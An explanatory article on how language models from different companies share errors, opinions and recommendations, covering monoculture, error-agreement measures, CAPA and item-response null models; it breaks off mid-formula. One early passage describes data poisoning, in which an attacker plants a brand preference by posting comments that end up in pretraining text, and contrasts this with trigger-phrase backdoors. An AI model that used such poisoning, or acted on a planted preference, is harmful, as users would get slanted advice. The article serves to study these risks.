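# Shared errors, opinions and recommendations across language models from different developers

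## What it means for separately built models to share a preference

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. Competing companies build them separately and largely in secret, yet the assistants often give the same answer to the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that this extends to their mistakes. Such agreement matters to anyone who treats several assistants as independent advisers, and to people whom employers or lenders screen with different models. A more speculative worry is that a leaning somebody deliberately put into one model might turn up in others. Much of the research uses the term algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers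 rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms whose outputs strongly correlate.

Suppose someone asks five assistants from five companies which running shoe a beginner should buy. Five makers, Brands A to E, sell comparable shoes, and all five assistants recommend Brand B. If each assistant had picked a maker at random, the chance of all five picking Brand B would be one in 3,125. The agreement is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but its actual cause is much less clear.

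Brand B may be the right answer. If it cushions better and lasts longer than its rivals, five assistants agreeing on it is no stranger than five calculators agreeing on a sum. Many product questions have a defensible answer, even if "best shoe for a beginner" is less clear-cut than arithmetic.

Another possibility is that reviewers and forum posters name Brand B first, out of habit or because its maker advertises more. Anyone who learned about running shoes only by reading would come away with that name. The five companies could have trained their models on entirely different pages and still ended up with the same preference, because any large enough collection of writing about running would favour Brand B.

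The models could also have learned the preference from a common source, such as one buying guide in all five companies' training text. Unlike a preference for a general favourite, this one would depend on that guide alone. If the guide had recommended Brand C, all five assistants would now recommend Brand C, whatever everyone else wrote.

Someone may also have planted the preference, meaning they put it into a model on purpose through its training data. A planted preference shows in ordinary use, whereas a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only after a trigger phrase. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, hoping that they will end up in training text and tilt future models toward one of two competitors. The researchers trained the test models themselves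 and used the pairs Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The possibility that a planted preference could spread from one company's model to another's and appear in five products at once is an inference from separate findings, and no such case is on record.

These explanations can be true at the same time. Someone who wants to plant a preference would benefit from getting it into a source that all five companies use, and would find it easier to plant one for a brand that people already like. Brand B might also deserve the praise.

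It may not be possible to tell from the answers alone why models share a preference. Suppose that five assistants each name Brand B nine times in ten. All five name it about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), whether the reason is quality, popularity, a shared buying guide or a paid campaign. Someone who thought a campaign a hundred times less likely than ordinary popularity should still think so after reading all five replies. Asking the same question another thousand times doesn't help. Tests of the shoes, counts of what people write about them, and the training data could separate the explanations. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the related point that a claim that models agree too much needs a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement to expect if the models were independent.

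### How a model acquires a leaning

Developers begin with pretraining, the largest training stage. The model starts as a set of random numbers. Software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) each report more than ten trillion tokens.

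Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that comes from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public pages. The best-known crawl is Common Crawl, which anyone can download. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Before a model trains on a page, a crawler has to fetch it, and extraction software has to keep the relevant words while stripping out menus and layout. The page then has to pass filters, which for Dolma 3 include rules on length and repetition, a language check, and a classifier that scores the quality of the writing.

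This procedure gives a model a preference among shoe brands even though nothing in it is specific to shoes. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of sentences that begin "a good first running shoe is" continue with Brand B, 20% with Brand A and 20% with Brand C, a well-trained model gives those brands probabilities near 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

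A model's recommendations can be more lopsided than the probabilities it learned. A setting called temperature controls how closely the model sticks to its most probable continuation. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 Brand B appears 60% of the time, at *T* = 0.5 it appears 82% of the time, and as *T* approaches zero it appears always. So a modest majority in the training text can become the model's only recommendation. Two models that learned different probabilities for Brand B, such as 0.6 and 0.45, will both recommend it every time at a low enough temperature, provided it is the most probable brand in each.

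Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and answers. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on ranked answers, so "preference" here means a preference for one answer over another, not for a brand. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for correct outputs.

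A preference can enter or grow at any of these steps. The person who writes the sample answers about sports gear may always recommend Brand B. Raters may prefer an answer that confidently names one brand to one that says "it depends on your feet". This doesn't favour Brand B in particular, but it makes the model less likely to mention its second choice. A reward for correctness has little effect on shoe recommendations, which have no single correct answer. Fortier and colleagues set out to determine how much of a shared answer comes from post-training and how much pretraining had already settled.

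Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, typically a smaller or newer model on a large model's answers. The new model can pick up a shoe recommendation from those answers without ever training on a shoe review. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, trained partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The purposes it lists for model-written data include coding, reasoning and safety, so that text may rarely mention shoes. Still, a preference can pass from one generation of models to the next.

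### Where two companies' pipelines touch

European law now gives outsiders a partial view of this. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, on a form that comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). On that form OpenAI and Anthropic list these sources, among others:

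| Source of training data | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public web crawl | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| The company's own crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Other public datasets | Third-party sets from public repositories and online platforms | Sets on GitHub and Hugging Face, among others |
| Private data from third parties | Yes, suppliers unnamed | Yes, suppliers unnamed |
| Data that models wrote | OpenAI's own models and unnamed third-party models | Unnamed language models, including some unreleased Anthropic ones |

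Common Crawl is the most obvious source of training data that OpenAI and Anthropic could share, since a buying guide in one of its releases is available to both companies. Their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, can also visit the same public guide. The guide may still not reach both companies' training data, because a site owner can block one crawler and admit the other, and a page that passes one company's filters may fail the other's.

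Private suppliers are harder to assess. A firm that sells sample conversations about consumer products to several developers could put the same Brand B answer into each of their models, either deliberately or through one employee's habits. Neither company names its suppliers, so outsiders can't check whether they share any.

One company's model could directly influence another's through model-written training data. OpenAI refers to third-party models, which leaves this possible, but it doesn't disclose whose models they are or whether any belongs to a competitor. This could also happen unintentionally, for example if a runner posts one assistant's advice on a forum and a rival company's crawler collects the page.

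Models from different developers are most closely connected when they share a base model. Tülu 3, a family of openly documented assistants, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Any other developer who starts there gets the same weights, along with whatever preference about running shoes the base model has learned. OLMo 3's developers, by contrast, pretrained their own models from scratch.

All this shows that training pipelines can overlap, but very little about where they do. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the EU summaries, complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version. Common Crawl adds new versions over time, so a guide can be in one and missing from the next. The group also found no provider that listed the specific websites it crawls.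 AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview that has since grown to 80 summaries, gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ and Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency, and both a D+ for usefulness.

### Three things called monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a field planted with one crop. According to Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it in computer security, in 1997. The idea became a public controversy when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that reliance on Microsoft's operating systems left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses at the same time. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied it to algorithms that screen job and loan applicants. They showed in a mathematical model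 that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is the more accurate choice for each user alone.

Writers now use the word for three different things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

One thing separately built models can share is components. Kleinberg and Raghavan considered many decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended this to systems that are built alike because they share training data or an underlying model. In the shoe case, the shared component is the buying guide that all five companies trained on. Sharing a component is a fact about how the models were built, so it holds even if the assistants recommend five different brands.

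The five assistants' outputs are correlated because they all name Brand B. This can happen even if the assistants have no components in common, if Brand B is the right answer or the popular one. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat the link between shared components and shared results as something to test. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers who share components will fail the same people more often.

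Their main concern is with the people. They use the term outcome homogenization for the situation in which the same individual gets a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it with a ratio. For *k* decision-makers, where number *i* rejects a fraction *f*ᵢ of all applicants,

$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ reject the same person}]}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

The denominator is the share of people whom everyone would reject if the decisions were independent. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, they should jointly reject one person in eight. If all three reject the same half, they jointly reject one in two, and *H* is 4. A value of 1 means no more joint rejection than chance predicts. In the shoe case, the maker of Brand C is like an applicant rejected by every employer, because no assistant ever recommends its shoes.

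Even without algorithms, human hiring managers with the same needs or the same social biases can reject the same people everywhere, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Identical algorithms also don't guarantee identical outcomes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) imagine firms that hire one after another from a single shared ranking. The first firm takes the top candidate, and the next hires the runner-up, whom the first passed over. They warn against judging algorithmic monoculture by a quick comparison with agriculture. The hiring example is one case where the comparison fails, because one firm's hire leaves the next firm free to choose someone else, while a pest that kills one plant does not thereby spare its neighbour.

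## How often models make the same mistake

Researchers measure shared mistakes with multiple-choice questions because these have an answer key. Without a key, as when five assistants recommend the same shoe, nobody can tell whether they share a bias or are simply right. If two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the quality of that answer can't explain the match, unless the key itself is wrong, which sometimes happens. Researchers therefore calculate the models' error agreement, which is how often they pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

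Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and there are 100 questions that both miss. If they picked independently and at random among the three wrong options, they would match on about 33 of those 100. If they match on 60 instead, their error agreement is 60%, the average that Kim and colleagues measured on one large set of questions. Random picking would almost never produce 60 matches, because its standard deviation is about 4.7 matches (the square root of 100 × ⅓ × ⅔), which puts 60 more than five standard deviations above 33.

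The count leaves out questions that either model gets right, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by answering correctly. These two models give the same answer to 760 of the 1,000 questions, and 700 of those answers are correct.

Error agreement also doesn't measure how often the models fail together. If the two models in the example each missed their 200 questions independently, they would miss only about 40 of the same questions, but they share 100. Some researchers therefore divide the 60 matches by the 300 questions that at least one model misses, which gives 20% instead of 60%. Percentages from different studies can't be compared unless they use the same denominator.

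### An early count

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) first tested only OpenAI's GPT-4o. He asked it nine reading-test questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each, with the answers in random order. On several questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and gave it only the lists of answers, it still chose some answers far more often than others. A model's mistakes are evidently not random guesses, so different models could plausibly favour the same wrong answers.

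Bradley used public records of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 difficult questions, many with ten options. For each pair of models, he took the questions both had missed and calculated how many times they would choose the same wrong answer if they picked at random. He then expressed the actual number of matches as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The lowest z-score of any pair was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

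The z-score of 13 is large partly because the test was large. The two models in the median pair both missed about 4,600 questions, so one standard deviation is only about half a percentage point, and a z-score of 13 corresponds to a match rate roughly six points above chance. This is strong evidence that the models' mistakes are related, but it doesn't show that they are closely related.

Bradley also found one question on which all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and six on which 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the answer marked correct was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional. Still, when nearly all models choose the same "wrong" answer, it is a good reason to check the answer key.

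### From 37 models to several hundred

Kim and colleagues measured agreement on three datasets. The largest came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. It listed 2,041 models, many of them other people's adaptations of a few well-known ones. The researchers started with the 500 most accurate, dropped those without usable records, and kept at most five from any individual who adapts existing models. The resulting dataset had 349 models and 12,032 questions with three to ten options each. For a question with *k* options, two random wrong answers match with probability 1/(*k* − 1), which averages 0.127 over the whole set. The models' average error agreement was 0.423, and all 60,726 pairs exceeded the random rate.

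Their other set of exam answers came from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard that also covers proprietary models. It included answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random. Of all pairs, 97.5% were above that random rate.

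Which leaderboard shows more agreement depends on how one corrects for chance. The agreement rate on Hugging Face is more than three times the random rate, while the rate on HELM is less than double. But HELM's rate could exceed chance by at most 67 points, and its actual excess was 40% of that maximum, compared with 34% on Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face figure of 42.3% is hard to reconcile with Bradley's results. Both come from MMLU-Pro questions, yet his median z-score implies a match rate of about 19%. Related models among the 349 don't explain the gap, since unrelated pairs also average about 40%. The two studies covered different models, and their records may come from different ways of posing the questions. For example, Kim and colleagues took the option each model ranked highest, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning may choose a different one. Their paper doesn't discuss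 Bradley's results, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. It is a reason to treat any single percentage as dependent on the test and procedure as well as on the models.

The third dataset is closer to something employers might do. The researchers paired 60 resumes with 30 job descriptions and had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate all 1,800 combinations for fit, from 1 to 10. Models can't choose the same wrong option when they give ratings, so the researchers hand-rated 450 of the combinations and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. They checked whether two models were too generous, or too harsh, about the same combinations. For a typical pair from different companies, the correlation between the models' errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect linear relation.

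The correlation of 0.65 probably overstates the similarity. If the human rater scored a resume too low, every model looks too generous about it, and the rater's mistake counts as an error the models share. The researchers acknowledge that judgements of fit are subjective, but the correlation doesn't correct for the rater's mistakes.

### Which models agree most

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each of several factors adds to the similarity of two models' errors, holding the other factors fixed. Each observation is a pair of models, and the outcome is the pair's error agreement or, for resumes, the correlation between their errors.

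| | Hugging Face | HELM | Resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Answers or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average pair with no tie | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Accuracy of one model | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Accuracy of the other model | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
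| Both accuracies together | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The accuracy rows give the effect of a model being one standard deviation more accurate than average. The row for both accuracies together gives the coefficient on an extra term, the product of the two models' accuracy scores. For resumes, accuracy means how closely a model's ratings follow the human ratings.

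On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the company. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, have a predicted error agreement (the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong) of 0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026, or about 0.74. For two models that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average, it is about 0.52, or 0.54 if they come from the same company. The weak pair still gives more matching wrong answers in total, because weak models are both wrong far more often. The study's other HELM regressions imply that the weak pair gives the same wrong answer on roughly 14% of all questions, against 7% for the strong pair.

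The results for Hugging Face models are different. Predicted agreement is about 0.45 between two strong models, 0.39 between two weak ones, and 0.38 between a strong and a weak one. Sharing both a company and an architecture has a larger effect, adding 14 points. This may be partly because the researchers chose these models from the top of the leaderboard, so the strong and weak ones do not differ much in accuracy. In the full regression, agreement also falls by about two points for each standard deviation of difference in size.

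"Same architecture" here means only that two models run on the same software design. A single label covers Meta's Llama models, dozens of adaptations of them, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model, which DeepSeek trained itself. The extra 7.6 points therefore combine the effect of a shared design with that of a shared base model. The distinction matters a lot for planted preferences, because a model may inherit opinions from its base model but not from its design.

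The regression's standard errors also look too small. The 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than the reported standard errors, which are at most about a third of a point. This makes little difference to effects as large as that of accuracy on HELM, but it matters more for smaller ones, such as the two points for sharing a company.

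In one unusual pair on the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They missed the same 3,100 or so questions, about 22% of the test, and gave different answers to about four of them. Palmyra X V3's accuracy was 78%, so text-unicorn missed practically every question that Palmyra X V3 missed. Two Llama models, one of which Meta openly derived from the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3. An undisclosed common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records would produce a figure like this, but the researchers established neither.

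### A score that corrects for accuracy

Error agreement ignores every question that at least one model gets right, which is most of the data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that uses all the questions. It builds on error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and subtracts the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement beyond 82% counts.

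Error consistency is flawed because it treats any two wrong answers to a question as agreement, even if the answers differ. If two models miss exactly the same 200 questions out of 1,000 but never give the same wrong answer, their error consistency is a perfect 1, although they contradict each other 200 times. A user who sees two different answers can tell that at least one is wrong, whereas a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Goel and colleagues therefore count differing wrong answers as disagreement.

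Their score is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It starts from the agreement that the models actually show:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, |*D*| is the number of questions, and *O*(*x*) is the list of options for question *x*. The two models give option *o* the probabilities *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*). Multiplying these and summing over the options gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The formula averages this chance over all questions.

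If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ, so a count of matching top answers would show no agreement. CAPA uses the probabilities and gives the models an agreement of 0.50 on that question. When a model's probabilities aren't available, CAPA assigns probability 1 to the answer the model gave and 0 to the rest.

The next step is to estimate how much agreement independent models would show:

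$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

*p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. For a well-calibrated model, this average is close to its accuracy. Their product is the chance that both models are right. The rest of the formula is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by the chance that two random wrong answers match. The null model assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, because a test can list them in any order and there is no general way to say which is more tempting. Real wrong options differ in how tempting they are, so the null model may underestimate how often two models would agree by chance.

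CAPA then puts the two together:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative score means that they agree less than independent models would.

For the two models in the opening example, which match on 60 of the 100 questions they both miss, observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.31. If the models matched on only 33 of the 100, the rate for random guessing, CAPA would still be 0.23, because they miss more of the same questions than expected by chance. CAPA therefore combines two kinds of similarity that error agreement keeps separate: missing the same questions and giving the same wrong answers. The models that miss the same 200 questions in different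 ways score 0.42 on CAPA instead of a perfect score, which seems a fairer description of them.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using the MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers, so that related models from one company would not drive the result. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy, both overall and within the separate subject categories of each benchmark.

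The researchers looked briefly for a cause of the trend but did not identify one. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in models that had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Models with a different internal design, called Mamba, did not seem to add much diversity.

The trend is across models of different ability, not across years, so it doesn't establish that the industry as a whole is converging. That would follow if developers keep making more accurate models and the relationship holds. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, but this is only partly independent confirmation because they used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Their HELM result is more independent.

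### Errors about the future

Forecasts of real events can also be scored once the outcomes are known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 70% forecast for something that does not happen has an error of 0.7.

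The correlation between the models' errors was 0.822 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.748 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation changed little, from 0.771 to 0.781. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

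The problem with this measurement is that each model's error includes the outcome, which is the same for all of them. If two forecasters independently wrote down random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 40% of the questions turned out to be yes, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.24 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two sets of errors would then be 0.24 divided by 0.28, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between GPT-4o and Claude. The three models may be similar, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't demonstrate it.

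Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters, but the comparison only works if that research computed errors in the same way. A better yardstick would have been the Metaculus crowd's own errors on the same 568 questions. The correlation also feeds Spiro's estimate that consulting all three models is worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The usual formula, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* forecasters with correlation *r*, gives 1.2.)

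All three models expected "yes" too often, which is better evidence of a shared leaning. On average, their forecasts were too high by 0.118 for GPT-4o, 0.071 for Claude and 0.140 for Gemini, whereas the errors of random forecasts centred on the right value would average out to about zero.

In the second part of the study, Spiro tested whether the models' errors had passed to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But crowds also move toward the truth as news comes in, and the models, which made their forecasts in 2025, would tend to be near the truth as well. Once Spiro controlled for this, the crowd had moved only about 2% of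 the way toward the models' forecasts, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Spiro calculated that a study of this size would miss a real effect that small about three times in four, and that finding it reliably would take about 500 questions. The sample also made a null result more likely, because Metaculus users are experienced forecasters. Their collective forecasts were far more accurate than any of the models', so they had little reason to defer to one. By February 2023, people had been able to use ChatGPT for about two months, and the version they used was not one of the models whose forecasts Spiro collected. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI errors spread among people who are less careful or who have had longer to form the habit of asking AI.

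Spiro also compared errors by topic. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd overestimated and underestimated on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, the crowd's forecasts were too high by 0.250 and the models' by 0.249. This fits the idea that models pick up mistakes from what people have already written. If so, a preference for Brand B might also have existed before any of the assistants. But five topics is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared on questions from after the launch, though that change could also be noise.

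### Which models the numbers describe

All the large measurements used models that their developers have since replaced. The newest dated model on Kim and colleagues' HELM list is an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Goel and colleagues tested models of about the same age, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Spiro published in 2026 but used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Strong models agreed more than weak ones in these studies, so today's models may agree even more, but that is an extrapolation.

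Smaller studies from 2026 suggest that the pattern persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to HELM's 60% because it appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is normally higher than the match rate between pairs. For example, if 87 out of 100 models choose one wrong option and the other 13 all choose another, only about 77% of pairs match.

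The same study took a majority vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of them. A majority can be less accurate than the best model simply because the other models are worse. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At that accuracy, a majority vote would be very unlikely to score only 84.3% unless many of the models failed on the same questions.

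*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked for cases in which a whole panel of models gave the same wrong answer. Four models from different families did so on 6 of 198 problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six problems were faulty. On one of the remaining four, all the models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. On another, they all miscounted a particle's revolutions in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. On a third, they named the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional shape. The models gave the same answers because they had all learned the same convention or shortcut; random slips would have produced four different answers.

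Yes-or-no questions need separate treatment because they have only one wrong answer. Two models that both miss such a question always give the same answer, so the useful measure is how often models fail together. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items, covering ten features of 300 writing systems, and found 172 that all four got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to miss nearly half the items, about as many as by random guessing, to produce that many shared failures. However, some writing systems are much more obscure than others, and models would fail together on those even if they had nothing else in common.

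As models improve, they make fewer mistakes to compare. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. In one comparison, the two models missed only 12 questions in common, and their tendency to choose the same wrong option was not statistically significant. With 12 questions, even a strong tendency would probably not reach significance. At HELM's average rate, two models would match on about seven of them, and random picking among three wrong options gives seven or more matches about 7% of the time. The study also found that the models were confident in their shared mistakes, so a user could not have spotted them by looking for hesitation.

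Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors models make when judging other models' work, on several sets of examples, and found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same provider. This is in line with Kim and colleagues' findings that sharing a company added only two points on HELM and had no significant effect on resume ratings. The Hugging Face results suggest the opposite, but many of those models are adaptations of the same few base models.

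*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes five answers from each model to every GPQA question. For any two models, it pairs each answer from one with each answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it measures how often both answers are wrong in the same way. It bases the expected level on how often wrong answers from all the remaining models match, instead of assuming that models pick evenly among the wrong options. Two models that choose the same wrong option therefore no longer look specially related if most other models choose it too.

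## How much agreement is too much

Any claim that models agree "more than chance" depends on an assumption about how much they would agree by chance. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models choose randomly among the wrong options when they err, and Goel and colleagues also accounted for each model's accuracy. Both baselines treat all questions as equally hard, but unrelated models will tend to fail on the same hard questions, just as students who have never met do on an exam.

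Jo and colleagues argue that the choice of null model is partly a matter of judgement. Their paper criticises the earlier baselines, and one of its authors, Nikhil Garg, also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

### An expectation based on accuracy alone

The simplest null model uses only the models' accuracies. If two independent models answer correctly with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

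$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

This gives 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%, for a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. It gives 68% for two models that are each right 80% of the time.

In the earlier example, two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both miss the same 100. Both are right on 700 others, so their results match on 80% of the questions. That is 12 points above the 68% expected from their accuracy alone, a gap far larger than luck would produce on 1,000 questions.

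Suppose that 600 of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and that each model independently has an even chance on each of the other 400. Each model then scores about 600 + 200 = 800, and any two models both miss about a quarter of the 400 hard questions, which is 100. This reproduces all the figures in the example, yet the models are independent once we know which questions are hard. Accounting for difficulty therefore removes the 12 points of excess agreement without changing any answers.

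Goel and colleagues' CAPA score has the same weakness. It gives these two models 0.23 even when they pick at random among the wrong options, all of which would come from the mix of easy and hard questions.

### Estimating difficulty from the answers

In practice nobody supplies a list of the 400 hard questions. Jo and colleagues therefore estimate item difficulty with item response theory, a method from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests. Exam designers have the same problem: they have a table of right and wrong answers, but they know neither how able the candidates are nor how hard the questions are. Item response theory estimates both at once. In its one-dimensional form,

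$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + b_i)$$

Here *Y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *j* answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The ability of model *j* is *θ*ⱼ. The difficulty of question *i* is set by *b*ᵢ, and in this version a higher *b*ᵢ means an easier question. The question's discrimination, *a*ᵢ, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *a*ᵢ is zero, a strong model does no better on the question than a weak one. Φ converts the total into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

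For example, suppose a strong model has an ability of 1, a weak one has an ability of −1, and the questions have a discrimination of 0.5. On an easy question (*b* = 1.5), the strong model has a 98% chance of being right and the weak one 84%. On a hard question (*b* = −1.5), their chances are 16% and 2%.

Software estimates the models' abilities and the questions' properties by finding the values that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable, with a penalty on extreme values to keep the estimates stable. The null model then assumes that, given these abilities and properties, one language model's result on a question carries no information about another's.

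The method has no outside information about difficulty. A question counts as hard because many of the models in the table missed it.

### The agreement that remains

After fitting the null model, Jo and colleagues compute each model's residual on each question, which is its actual result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its predicted probability of being right. Suppose the fit gives two models chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of answering a question correctly, and both get it wrong. Their residuals are −0.9 and −0.8. If two models often do much worse than expected on the same questions, they have something in common that ability and question difficulty don't explain.

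The researchers subtract each model's average residual, so that a fit that is too generous to one model overall doesn't look like agreement. They then calculate the correlation between two models' residuals across all the questions:

$$\hat\Sigma_{j\ell} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde R_{ij}\,\tilde R_{i\ell}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde R_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde R_{i\ell}^2}}$$

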